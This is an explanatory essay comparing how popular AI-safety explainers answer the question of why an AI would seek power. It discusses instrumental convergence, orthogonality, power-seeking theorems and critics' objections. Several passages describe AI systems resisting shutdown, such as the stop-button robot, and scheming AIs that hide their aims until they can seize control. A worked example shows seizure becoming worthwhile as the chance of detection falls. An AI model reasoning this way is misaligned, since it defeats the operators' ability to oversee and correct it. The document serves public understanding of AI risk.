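# How popular explainers answer "Why would an AI want power?"

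## The objection and the explainers that answer it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain so much control over the world's resources and institutions that humans can no longer correct them or switch them off. Some AI researchers treat it as a serious risk from future systems. A common first reaction is to ask why a machine would want such control. Ambition and the pleasure of giving orders are human traits, and it is not obvious what use a computer would have for either. People still raise this question. Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, a podcast episode with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, asked listeners, "Does greater intelligence come with a desire for power?"

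Anthropomorphism is attributing human traits, such as ambition or spite, to something that may lack them. The anthropomorphism objection is that takeover scenarios do this when they give machines a human drive for power. Popular introductions to AI risk mostly reply that power is useful for almost any goal, so a machine could seek it without craving it.

### Agents and goals

An agent is a system that chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects from them. A woman who buys a train ticket because she expects it to get her to her brother's house is acting as an agent. If she wants to see him for its own sake, seeing him is a terminal goal. Getting the ticket is an instrumental goal, which she pursues only because it helps her reach him. If he calls to say he is driving to her instead, she no longer needs the ticket. A man taking the train to a job interview needs a ticket too, so agents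 with different terminal goals can share an instrumental goal.

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different terminal goals would share certain instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any terminal goal. The explainers base most of their case on these two theses.

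The objection comes in four versions, and a good answer to one of them can leave another standing.

### "The drive to dominate evolved in animals"

The best-known statement of the objection is Pinker's (2015) short essay for the website Edge, *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*. AI dystopias, he wrote, "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argued that the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. Human goals came from natural selection, which shaped the hormone-sensitive brain circuits that sometimes produce despots. Computers did not evolve this way, so in his view a clever computer has no reason to share a despot's aims. He found it telling that few people who predict disaster imagine AI developing "along female lines", good at solving problems and with no wish to dominate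 anyone.

In 2019, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the same argument at greater length in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American. They compare intelligence to horns or claws, and argue that it no more produces a wish to rule than horns do. Humans easily confuse the two because intelligence helped violent primates like us rise in their groups. Animals have survival instincts because evolution favoured those that had them. AI systems did not evolve that way, so their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". As evidence, they cite other intelligent species. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. Female orangutans do not seek dominance, and the males sometimes fight over them. LeCun and Zador take this to suggest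 that the urge to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

*The Selfish Machine*, an academic paper on natural selection and AI, spells out an odd consequence of the argument: humans might have something to fear from an evolved intelligence in a distant galaxy, but not from an AI they built.

A few species are weak evidence, but they support only a modest conclusion, which the explainers accept. Pinker's statement that "being smart is not the same as wanting something" is very close to the orthogonality thesis. The disagreement is over whether an AI without a primate's drives could still have reasons to take control. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with a passage from "AI 2027", a forecast published in April 2025, in which an AI kills almost everyone on Earth because people have become "too much of an impediment" to its factories and solar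 panels. Showing that machines lack testosterone does not rule out that motive. *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), addressed to a blogger who co-wrote "AI 2027", begins its list of "preposterous" scenarios with an AI that consumes human bodies as raw material for paperclips. The scenario may well be preposterous, but the AI's motive is to make paperclips, which doesn't require a primate's drives either.

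In 2015 Pinker considered a similar scenario, in which an AI is so good at one of its programmed goals, "like commandeering energy", that it tramples on the others, such as human safety. In his example, however, a programmer has made taking energy a goal. In the explainers' argument nobody has, and the AI takes energy because it helps with whatever else the AI is doing. Pinker answered that engineers would build in safeguards, as they do with table saws, and would have plenty of time to do so because AI was progressing slowly. The claim about slow progress has not held up. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, points out that an internal OpenAI model recently solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Faster progress doesn't affect the point about evolution, which never depended on the pace.

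The evolutionary version of the objection depends on how AI systems are currently developed, which could change. An essay from the website Human Progress defends this version on the condition that people do not let AI systems evolve through blind natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, thinks the race between AI companies is already causing this. The essay answers that current development is more like the domestication of animals, with humans deciding which systems get to "reproduce" and favouring the friendly and obedient ones. But it concedes that AIs which copied themselves in the wild could turn into something like hardy weeds, and suggests banning such systems.

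### "Takeover stories copy films"

The Scientific American article also relies on this version. It cites HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that turns on its crew to save itself, and Skynet, the defence network in *The Terminator* that starts a nuclear war. The two scientists remark that a computer that will do anything to survive has become almost a natural law of science fiction.

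Taken alone, this objection is weak, because films also depict real dangers such as pandemics. In Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a conference talk, Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and sceptic, called the computer that takes over the world "a staple scifi trope". But he immediately added that enough people took the scenario seriously for it to deserve a serious answer, and then laid out their premises.

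The point is more useful as a reason to check whether film plots have influenced reports of what real systems do. The science writer Amanda Gefter does this in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). She starts with a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on American television about GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. (A language model is an AI system that developers train first to predict text, mostly written by people, and then to act as an assistant or agent.) In his telling, GPT-4 could not solve one of the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, so it hired a human online and lied to him about having a vision impairment. Gefter read the transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which had run the experiment, and judged Harari's version "wildly misleading". Her criticism counts against that anecdote and against anyone who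 rests the case for takeover on others like it, but the explainers' central argument does not depend on such anecdotes.

### "Software has no wants"

On this view, asking what an AI "wants" misuses the word, because it treats a program that has instructions as if it were a person with goals and wants.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to argue along these lines. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation, never released, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the view that advanced AI would kill everyone. Gowers (2026) recalls in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that his main argument was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anybody, and that we couldn't assume it would have them. He now classes his old arguments as "layer 1", meaning those that come to mind first and already have well-known rejoinders.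 He does not say that the rejoinders succeed, and he describes himself as far too uncertain to push any particular view of the risk.

Much here depends on what "want" means. In *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, a blog post that takes up Gowers's question, Cheung distinguishes a weak habit of using human words to predict what a system will do from a strong habit of treating the system as human in every respect. Cheung notes that the strong habit can produce false comfort as easily as false alarm, as when someone assumes that an AI won't go to extreme lengths over a stupid test because a person wouldn't. The definition of an agent given above requires only the weak habit, because it refers to expected outcomes and chosen actions, not feelings. A chess program "wants" to win in the sense that assuming so is a good way to guess its next move. Whether language models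 pursue outcomes in a similar way, and over how long a period, is a factual question that banning the word "want" would not answer.

### "The rational agent is an idealised human"

The Human Progress essay goes further than the other sceptics because it starts by accepting the explainers' reply. It agrees that the argument from instrumental convergence "requires no malice, no lust for power, no emotions at all", but objects that the argument still gives the imagined agent a human kind of goal. Evolved creatures have certain aims in every situation. Staying alive always matters to an animal, since almost everything else that evolution rewards depends on it, and humans also resist anyone who tries to change their aims. Until recently these were the only agents anyone had met, so people are inclined to assume that an artificial agent would also have lasting goals that hold in every context and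 would defend them.

The author's counterexample is again the chess program, whose "goal" extends no further than the game, or perhaps the move. No chess engine about to deliver mate resists being unplugged, even though unplugging it would prevent the mate. According to the author, future systems could be like this if designers give them goals of the form "do X only while you are running, and subject to further instructions". An intelligence might even have no overarching ends at all and simply understand things.

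The standard reply does not refute this version of the objection, because the reply's point has already been granted. This version is also the hardest to answer in a short video, because it questions the "agent" in the opening definitions and not the steps that follow from them. The researcher Eric Drexler has a related criticism, that highly capable AI need not take the form of one agent with goals of its own. The weak spot in the Human Progress essay is that it describes how designers should write goals, which is not evidence about the goals that training actually produces. The same essay calls current AI agents a "hot mess", unpredictable and often incoherent, and says that bad habits picked up from human text persist however hard developers try to remove them. If that is right, it is hard to be confident that developers could reliably give an AI a goal with clear limits.

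### The explainers

Some commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, a post on a forum for AI alignment research, loved Pinker's books and wondered how he could still be writing about an "alpha-male lust for domination". One guessed that he had never read about instrumental convergence and orthogonality, then asked what good introductions he could read, adding, "There's Robert Miles, but you could easily miss him."

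Miles studied computer science at the University of Nottingham and began a PhD in AI, which he left in 2011, according to the podcaster Shapira in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*. He became known through Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computing, where he talked about AI safety when academic computer science mostly ignored it. When he started his own channel, so many Computerphile viewers followed him that he thinks he had a thousand subscribers before he had a thousand views. He also narrates the animated channel Rational Animations. Shapira, who shares Miles's fears, credits his videos with "millions of views", but that figure doesn't show how many viewers changed their minds.

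In that interview, Miles states as a rule for his own work that simplifying an idea never has to involve saying a false sentence. The rule is good and demanding, but it does not guard against leaving out an assumption, and three of the four versions of the objection above are complaints about assumptions. He also told Shapira that he now feels more drawn to videos that explain why a claim he keeps hearing is wrong, and a video answering this objection would fit that description.

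AISafety.info is a question-and-answer site that Miles founded. It was developed under the name "Stampy's AI Safety Info", after Stampy, a bot in his online community. By its soft launch in October 2023, the site had 280 answers live and hundreds more in draft. Volunteers wrote some of the answers and built the software, and small teams of paid editors improved and extended the material during two three-month fellowships. In the launch announcement, the site's team asked specialists to criticise the answers in their own areas before a large audience arrived from Miles's channel. The team also promised to make a chatbot that specialises in AI alignment more prominent.

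AISafety.info's *What is this site about?* limits the site's subject mainly to human extinction caused by future, misaligned AI. An AI is misaligned if its goals differ from those its designers or users intended, which excludes cases where people order an AI to do harm. The site therefore has to explain why an AI would do something so drastic without being told to, which is why the question about power matters so much to it. The site aims to inform readers without advocating any particular policy, and to reflect the views of AI safety researchers in general, including all the major positions where they disagree.

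That is a fair description of a field, but people mostly enter AI safety because they already think there is a problem. Pinker and LeCun are not in the group the site sets out to represent. Arepo, a self-described non-expert, probably isn't either. After two or three hundred hours of technical safety work, Arepo concluded in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (2026) that the thesis may be too murky to predict anything. Readers can expect the site to give a careful account of what safety researchers believe, but they will need to look elsewhere for the strongest sceptical arguments.

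The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, is a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from powerful technologies. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Its FAQ pages on AI, which include a list of common myths, therefore come from an organisation with policies to promote. It has also aired the opposing view, hosting Pinker on its podcast in 2020 with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has done much to popularise the argument from instrumental convergence.

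## Power as a means to other goals

Russell summarizes the argument as "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to protect itself once it recognizes that it can't deliver the coffee if it is destroyed, even if it doesn't fear death or enjoy being alive. The explainers apply the same reasoning to money, energy, computing power and influence over people.

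### The argument in four steps

1. An AI has some terminal goal.
2. Staying in operation, keeping that goal unchanged and gaining resources would each make the AI more likely to achieve it.
3. The AI is capable enough to work this out.
4. So it seeks these things, although it places no value on them for their own sake.

Miles explained this in a 2018 video, "Why Would AI Want to do Bad Things? Instrumental Convergence", and again in a 2021 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *AI Safety and Solutions*. His main example is money. One person wants to cure cancer, another wants a good stamp collection and a third wants to win a marathon. Money would probably help all of them, so you can predict that a stranger will be pleased to get some even if you don't know their goals.

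His example for machines is a robot that makes tea. It is about to knock over a vase, and its owner runs to press the stop button. The robot can't make tea if it is stopped, so it treats the button like any other obstacle and tries to keep the owner away from it. A smarter robot might avoid the vase while the owner can reach the button, and stop being careful once the owner can't.

Step 3 applies only to a system general enough to reason about its own off switch, a condition Miles states explicitly. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, plays Go far better than any human, but its calculations cover only moves in Go, so they can't include someone pulling its plug. Miles therefore traces the danger first to generality and second to capability. This is a fair reply to the Human Progress essay's example of a chess engine, which doesn't resist being unplugged because its calculations cover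 only the game. It doesn't address the essay's other suggestion, that designers could give even a general system goals with narrow limits.

Spencer Greenberg, who hosts the podcast, proposed a limit of this kind, in which the AI's goal is to have a million dollars in the bank and it gets no credit for more. Miles answered that no plan is sure to work, so the AI can always raise its chance of success slightly by aiming for a billion dollars, or by building more and more machinery to check the balance. He admitted that such examples always end up in "wacky sci-fi territory" and that nothing real behaves like a perfect maximiser, but said that these problems matter more the closer a real system comes to being one.

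### How AISafety.info's answer changed

Two versions of AISafety.info's answer share most of their material. Both explain instrumental goals with a donor who would stop giving if the money turned out to help nobody. Both then imagine an AI whose only terminal goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The five instrumental goals that Bostrom named follow:

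- self-preservation, because a destroyed AI makes no paperclips
- keeping its goal intact, because an AI that came to want something else would make fewer of them
- better reasoning
- better technology
- more resources, such as money, energy and social influence

The version that AISafety.info posted on the forum LessWrong ends with a comparison to people, who want many different things but often converge on "making money" or "going to college". A later version, *What is instrumental convergence?*, from a redesign of AISafety.info, drops that comparison and ends with the claim that an AI with goals "would by default want to seize control of the world".

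The later text is more careful at the start than the earlier one. It calls instrumental convergence a thesis rather than an idea, and says agents share "certain" instrumental goals rather than "very similar" ones. Before the conclusion, it adds that an AI trying to cure cancer would have much the same reasons as the paperclip maker, because resources are useful and limited whatever the goal. It also extends the reasoning to goals that sound limited, because more power and fewer threats make success more likely, "whatever 'success' means for that agent".

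Those additions support the claim that control of the world would be *useful* to an AI with almost any goal. They don't show that an AI would think control worth pursuing, or that it would want nearly that much power. The old ending had the opposite weakness. It used humans as evidence, which invited the anthropomorphism objection, and that evidence suggested only a mild desire for power, because most people who want money stop far short of seeking world domination.

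*Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives one reason an AI might go further. A superintelligence would prefer that humans not build a second one, which could compete with it for resources or destroy it. It doesn't control when that might happen, so it could have to act early. But the page links the wish for an undivided universe to "open-ended preferences that aren't fundamentally satiable", and wanting to fetch a coffee isn't such a preference. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the same distinction. Survival helps a coffee-fetcher only until it has fetched the coffee, so the paper concentrates on systems with broad goals. The revised answer needs more argument to support its sentence about limited goals.

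### From "useful" to "sought"

*Instrumental convergence*, a wiki article hosted on GreaterWrong, describes a very capable player at the start of a complicated game who must choose between "gather more resources later" and "never gather any more resources later". It argues that we can guess the choice without knowing the player's strategy. The guess seems right, but making that choice requires no effort or sacrifice, unlike taking over the world.

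In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow stresses the difference between saying that power would be useful to an agent and saying that the agent will pursue it, although his main argument doesn't depend on this. He writes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because the time it would take matters more to him than the wealth. Whether something is worth pursuing depends on what the attempt requires, how likely it is to fail, what happens if it fails, and what else the agent could do. An AI that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk. Gallow complains that the phrase "will be incentivised" blurs the two claims, because people defend it as meaning that power would be useful, then use it to predict that the AI will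 pursue power.

A second gap opens when an agent has several goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that what helps with one of an agent's goals need not help with the whole set. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the everyday version: money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He separates three claims that discussions of convergence often run together:

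- Some things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue those things.
- They would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

AISafety.info's reasons bear on the first of these, and its revised conclusion is close to the third.

Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote one of the most detailed versions of the case for worry, is more guarded than the popular texts. His argument concerns systems that are powerful, agentic and misaligned. In a passage that Tarsney quotes in a paper discussed below, he writes that an agent pursuing problematic objectives will generally have "incentives, other things equal, to gain and maintain forms of power". "Other things equal" means that something else the agent cares about or fears could outweigh those incentives. A short video can easily leave out this qualification, but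 much of the disagreement is about whether other things would be equal.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an AI cares only about completing a task, and it can do so with probability 0.90 using the resources its operators gave it. If it successfully seized more, the probability would rise to 0.95. But the operators stop an attempted seizure with probability *q*, and then the task fails.

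Seizing gives it a 0.95 × (1 − *q*) chance of success. That beats 0.90 only if *q* is below 1 − 0.90/0.95, or about 5.3%.

| Chance that the operators stop the seizure | Chance of success if the AI tries | Better than 0.90? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.76 | No |
| 10% | 0.855 | No |
| 5.3% | about 0.90 | Break-even |
| 1% | about 0.94 | Yes |

When *q* is 20%, the AI leaves the extra resources alone even though they would be useful to it, which is Gallow's point. If the AI becomes better at avoiding detection, so that *q* falls to 1%, seizing resources becomes the better plan, even though its goal is the same and it hasn't come to value power for its own sake. Good behaviour from a weak system is therefore limited evidence of how a stronger one would behave.

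Gallow doubts claims that intelligence lowers the cost of power. He argues that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says costs will be low is assuming something about the agent's desires. That is right about some costs, but *q* depends on how well the AI can evade its operators and how well they can watch it, not on what the AI wants.

Greater capability can also weaken the case for seizing resources. If a better AI could do the task with probability 0.99 unaided and 0.995 with seized resources, it should try to seize them only if *q* is below about 0.5%. A safe alternative has a similar effect. If asking for a larger budget gets the original AI to 0.94 at no risk, seizing resources is worthwhile only if *q* is below about 1.1%. The same reasoning applies to Miles's point about certainty, because pursuing the last bit of certainty makes sense only if the attempt adds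 less risk than it removes. But if seizing resources raises the chance of success on a hard task from 0.10 to 0.50, it is worth trying even when the operators would stop the AI almost 80% of the time. This is a good reason to worry more about AIs with very ambitious goals than about tea-making robots.

The bank robbery example fits this calculation too. Suppose the AI also cares about the people it would harm, and counts that harm as equivalent to losing more than five percentage points of success. It will then not seize the resources even if *q* is zero. The outcome therefore depends on whether training makes the AI care enough about those people, since the orthogonality thesis implies that intelligence alone would not.

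In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) describes an agent's power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. He proves that if a new position widens that range in every direction, an agent that maximises expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) will accept a small enough risk to reach it. This holds whatever the agent's goals are, unless it is indifferent between all outcomes.

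Real options rarely compare so neatly. Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. An agent that finds most outcomes fine wants protection against the few terrible ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants the power to bring about its few favourites. He expects convergence to predict more about AIs with a real chance at near-absolute power, and relatively little about AIs in a crowded world where nobody can hope for it. Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. In a group of friends who would each accept any pizza topping another suggested, everyone has absolute power over the pizza. Agents that want different things and won't defer to each other can't all have that kind of power.

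Tarsney thinks the thesis contains "a non-trivial grain of truth", though he doesn't claim to have shown that real AIs will be dangerous. But he notes that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power "would be more than enough to worry about". The sceptics' best arguments are against calling takeover the default, and a much lower probability could still justify a good deal of caution.

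### What the theorems prove

People who want something firmer than thought experiments often cite theorems that Alexander Turner and four colleagues published in 2021. Their model is a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. Later rewards count for less, by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. The power of a state *s* is, roughly, how well an agent starting there could expect to do if we don't know which rewards it is after:

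Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here V\* is the total discounted reward from the best available course of action, R(*s*) is the reward for the starting state, and E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. The fraction in front keeps the figure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

In one example from Turner and his colleagues, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right that offers slightly more freedom of movement, or shut down for good. They prove that, across all the ways of shuffling a given set of rewards among the states, the right-hand room is the best choice at least as often as the left-hand room, and the left-hand room is the best choice at least as often as shutdown. In a simpler case, one large prize is placed in one of four states, one of which is shutdown. In three of the four arrangements, a patient agent has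 to stay switched on to collect the prize.

The results above are mathematical theorems. Turner and his colleagues then conjecture that agents who care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. The theorems don't establish this, and Thorstad has three objections to using them as if they did.

He argues first that they answer a different question. If an AI were already set on taking over, its reasons for avoiding shutdown would help explain why people couldn't simply switch it off, but they don't explain why it would be set on taking over. An agent that wants to save the whales would also like to be in a good position to get what it wants, which is all that "power" means in the model.

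His second objection is more damaging. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can only count sheep and which it can never leave. With enough states in Dreamland, the same theorem implies that agents will tend to go there. If they do, engineers have an easy fix. If they don't, presumably because a sensible agent would see that one way of counting sheep is as good as another, then the number of available states is a poor guide to what agents do, and it can't show that they will avoid shutdown either. Russell's coffee argument avoids this objection because it doesn't depend on the number of states, only on the claim that the robot's particular goal requires a working robot.

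Thorstad's last objection is that the shuffles don't describe how any agent gets its values. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. There are many worse things he could do to her, such as blackmail or murder, and most shuffles of his values would favour one of them. That doesn't mean he narrowly escaped being a criminal, because his upbringing didn't shuffle his values at random. Training doesn't shuffle an AI's values at random either.

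How reassuring this is depends on how good the training is. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, and it refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model can identify the right answer, but it's much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do on a long task with few people watching. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* mentions later theorems that cover agents that act suboptimally or learn their own goals, though Thorstad expects many of his remarks to apply to work that builds on Turner's.

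In his main argument, Gallow uses a different model. He picks an agent's desires at random and asks which choices those desires would make rational. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping more choices open later and preserving one's desires, but none towards survival, resources or the other items on Bostrom's list. The bias towards keeping choices open may even count against getting rid of humans, since doing so would leave fewer agents to interact with.

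### The pill and the timing problem

To explain why an AI would resist having its goals changed, Miles asks parents to imagine a magic pill. It would give them a single goal, killing their own children, and once they had achieved it they would be perfectly happy for life, even though they would be in prison. Miles says no parent would take the pill, because parents judge that future by the values they have now. An agent that values A would likewise resist being changed to value B, because it would then do little to achieve A.

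Miles's pill example is memorable but awkward to use against a charge of anthropomorphism. Much of the horror comes from a parent's love for a child, and an AI with a goal about paperclips need not have any similar feeling. Miles notes that certain models of an agent would take the pill, exchanging a hard goal for an easy one. The revised AISafety.info answer makes the point without a human analogy, in terms of the number of paperclips that would go unmade.

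Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that even this reasoning fails. Instrumental rationality requires agents to take the necessary means to the goals they have. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She paints on the first day without pressing the button, and on the second day she leaves the wall unfinished because she no longer wants it blue. They argue that she never fails to take a required means to a goal she has at the time.

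A critic quoted in a LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replies that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall blue at that moment and knowingly chooses something that will prevent it. This seems right for anyone whose goal is for the wall to end up blue, and not merely to succeed at whatever she wants at the time. Another commenter says the difference lies in how an agent scores the future. An agent that scores every later state by its present goal has a reason to protect that goal, while one that scores each state by whatever goal it will have by then has a reason to switch to a very easy goal, like the pill-taker in Miles's example.

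Southan replied that the paper argues only that instrumental rationality alone would not make an AI keep its goals, and leaves open that AIs might keep them for other reasons. Even if the paper is right, it removes only goal preservation from Bostrom's list and does not affect the arguments about survival and resources. It also offers little reassurance about goals because, as another participant pointed out, Hendrycks does not assume that AIs will preserve their goals and lists gradual goal drift as a danger in its own right.

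## Indifference instead of malice

In their second group of answers, the explainers argue that an AI that felt nothing and hated nobody could still do enormous harm if it was very good at pursuing a goal that took no account of people. They say the danger doesn't depend on a machine becoming conscious and turning on its makers, which even readers who accept that power is useful may still picture.

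### The anthill

The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* mocks news stories that report Stephen Hawking's warning about the rise of robots beside a picture of an armed, evil-looking one. It says these stories summarise the scenario that AI researchers *don't* worry about. If a driverless car hits you, it makes no difference to you whether the car is conscious. An AI also doesn't need a robot body to cause harm, since with an internet connection it could pay or manipulate people to act for it. Nor does it need to be evil: "The real worry isn't malevolence, but competence." People don't generally hate ants, but they would still destroy an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam.

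The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* repeats the anthill example and adds one about an obedient car. Told to get you to the airport as fast as possible, the car might deliver you "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit". The institute's *AI FAQ* (2015) describes a planner who must reduce San Francisco's traffic at all costs and closes the bridges from 5 to 10 in the morning.

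These examples are a good answer to the complaint that takeover stories copy films, because nobody in them has a villain's motives. The anthill example explains how people could die as a side effect of an AI's plans, but it doesn't explain why the AI would want control over people, because the ants don't try to stop the dam. The institute covers that only briefly, with a geoengineering AI that treats human attempts to stop it as a threat, which is another case of instrumental convergence.

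The anthill analogy also relies on the AI being indifferent to people. Planners sometimes move a road to protect a rare newt, because enough people care about newts. So a lot depends on whether an AI would care about people even a little, and the institute's examples are dated on this point. They mostly describe an AI whose maker "programmed" it with a goal but left something out. Developers don't write a language model's goals into its code this way. Its behaviour comes from training, much of it on human writing.

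### What AISafety.info now concedes

In 2024, AISafety.info answered no to the question *Is AI safety about systems becoming malevolent or conscious?* It said that villains make for compelling storytelling, but "experts generally aren't worried about this". It quoted Russell's statement that the main concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions. On this account, the danger is that a highly competent system indifferent to human life would harm people as a side effect, as people kill insects while doing something else.

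By 2026 the site had a longer answer, *Is the worry that AI will become malevolent or conscious?* It still says no, but it admits that researchers' scenarios have "some vague similarities" to the fictional picture:

- **Leaps in ability.** A language model such as GPT-5.1 doesn't learn from its conversations once training is over, so it wouldn't suddenly become brilliant by itself. A newly trained successor might be much smarter, though.
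- **Agency.** AI systems might increasingly pursue outcomes in the world instead of just answering questions, and companies are already pushing for this.
- **Self-knowledge.** They might learn more about what they are, who made them and how their training works.
- **A hidden schemer showing itself.** An AI with goals incompatible with ours might behave well for strategic reasons until it saw a chance to seize power.

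The site rejects the idea that consciousness causes any of this. A developer could turn a passive model into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best decision and having it act on each answer. It isn't clear why this would give the model experiences. There is also no reason to expect all these changes to arrive at the same moment as consciousness.

The newer text drops the sentence about experts, the Russell quotation and the phrase "turn evil". It now describes malevolence only as "less central" than indifference. The 2024 text described harm as a side effect, but in the newer one the AI harms us "for instrumental reasons when we get in the way", which is closer to what a takeover would involve. The newer text keeps the insect example, which suited the old version better because people don't need to deceive insects before killing them.

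The newer answer is more candid and therefore less soothing. An AI that hides its aims until it can win behaves like a film villain and differs only in motive. This answers sceptics who find it implausible that an AI would hate people, but offers little to those who doubt that it would scheme.

### Why the stamp collector isn't stupid

Miles deals with other complaints in his video "Intelligence and Stupidity: The Orthogonality Thesis". He had earlier described on Computerphile an extremely powerful AI whose only goal is to collect stamps, and which turns the whole world into them. Some viewers commented that such a device would be stupid. Others wrote that a superintelligence would be better than us at moral reasoning, so if it decided to kill us, that must be the right thing to do.

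Miles begins with the philosopher David Hume's idea that statements about how things *are* can never establish, by themselves, how they *ought* to be. For example, "It's snowing, so you ought to put on a coat" relies on the unstated assumption that you ought to stay alive. The other reasons for wearing the coat are all facts: snow means cold, people without coats get cold, and people who get too cold die.

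He then defines intelligence as whatever allows an agent to choose actions that achieve its goals. In practice this means being good at answering "is" questions, such as what the world is like and what would happen if the agent took a given action, while the agent's goals supply the "ought".

A terminal goal can't be stupid, because it doesn't serve any further goal that it could be judged against. A belief, by contrast, can be stupid given the evidence, as when someone looks out at a snowman and concludes that it's a warm day. An action can be stupid given a goal, but going out in the snow without a coat is sensible if you have just left a sauna. Instrumental goals are also judged by the goal they serve, so finding a pogo stick is a stupid way to reach a distant town but a good way to have fun. Collecting stamps looks stupid to us because it would be a poor way of getting what humans want,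 and human goals would look stupid to the stamp collector "because they result in so few stamps".

Miles grants that a superintelligence might understand human ethics perfectly, but the stamp collector would use that understanding to manipulate people into giving it stamps. AISafety.info draws the same distinction in *Wouldn't a superintelligence be smart enough to avoid misunderstanding our instructions?* Its example is an AI that is told to eradicate cancer and kills every living thing, knowing that nobody intended this. The literal obedience in this example is dated, since developers now train assistants to work out what users mean, but an AI can still know what people want without wanting it too.

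### Who is anthropomorphising?

Miles points out that we call actions stupid without mentioning a goal because we take normal human goals for granted. This shorthand is harmless when we talk about humans, but applying it to a machine is anthropomorphism, because it assumes that anything clever must share human good sense. The sceptics' charge of anthropomorphism can therefore also be made against their own optimism.

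Bostrom (2012) begins *The Superintelligent Will*, the paper that named the orthogonality thesis, by comparing the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. They seem vastly different to us, he writes, but among all possible minds they are close neighbours. An alien would at least have evolved, so it might care about food, injury or its offspring, and perhaps about loyalty and its reputation. An AI need not care about any of these. Bostrom also avoids the term "AI drives" because it suggests an inner urge, and an agent can have good instrumental reasons to act without one, as people do when they file their tax returns.

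Pinker and LeCun also start from the fact that AI systems didn't evolve as we did. The explainers' best reply to this evolutionary version of the objection is that if a machine has no will to dominate because it didn't evolve, it also lacks the inherited sympathy that restrains most people. This reply was stronger in 2012 than it is now, because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and could plausibly pick up some human values from it.

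### Possible or likely?

AISafety.info's *What is the orthogonality thesis?* acknowledges that the thesis shows only that a misaligned superintelligence is possible, not that one is likely or that alignment is difficult. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* supports a stronger form, in which pursuing a strange goal involves no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve it. If an alien offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have no special trouble working out how to make lots of them, so the reasoning doesn't depend on being fond of paperclips. This argument is persuasive, but it doesn't show which goals AI developers will produce.

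Miles's video ends with a much stronger claim, that knowing an agent's level of intelligence "doesn't tell you anything about its goals". The gap between "is" and "ought" can't support this, because two things can be correlated even if neither logically implies the other. For example, knowing a country's wealth helps you guess the height of its people.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises this slide from "possible" to "unrelated" and names the video as an example. In the author's small poll on what the thesis implies, 14 of 16 people chose little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility, so the polls don't show how common the confusion is. The post also cites a comment in which Miles asks "why should we believe we will hit the target?" unless there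 is a specific reason to expect AI goals to come from a tiny part of a huge range.

One such reason is that almost all developers are aiming at the target, since they don't want to wipe out the world. How much this helps depends on how well their training methods work. AISafety.info warns against reading the thesis to mean that real AI design is equally likely to produce any set of goals.

### Can a superintelligence question its goals?

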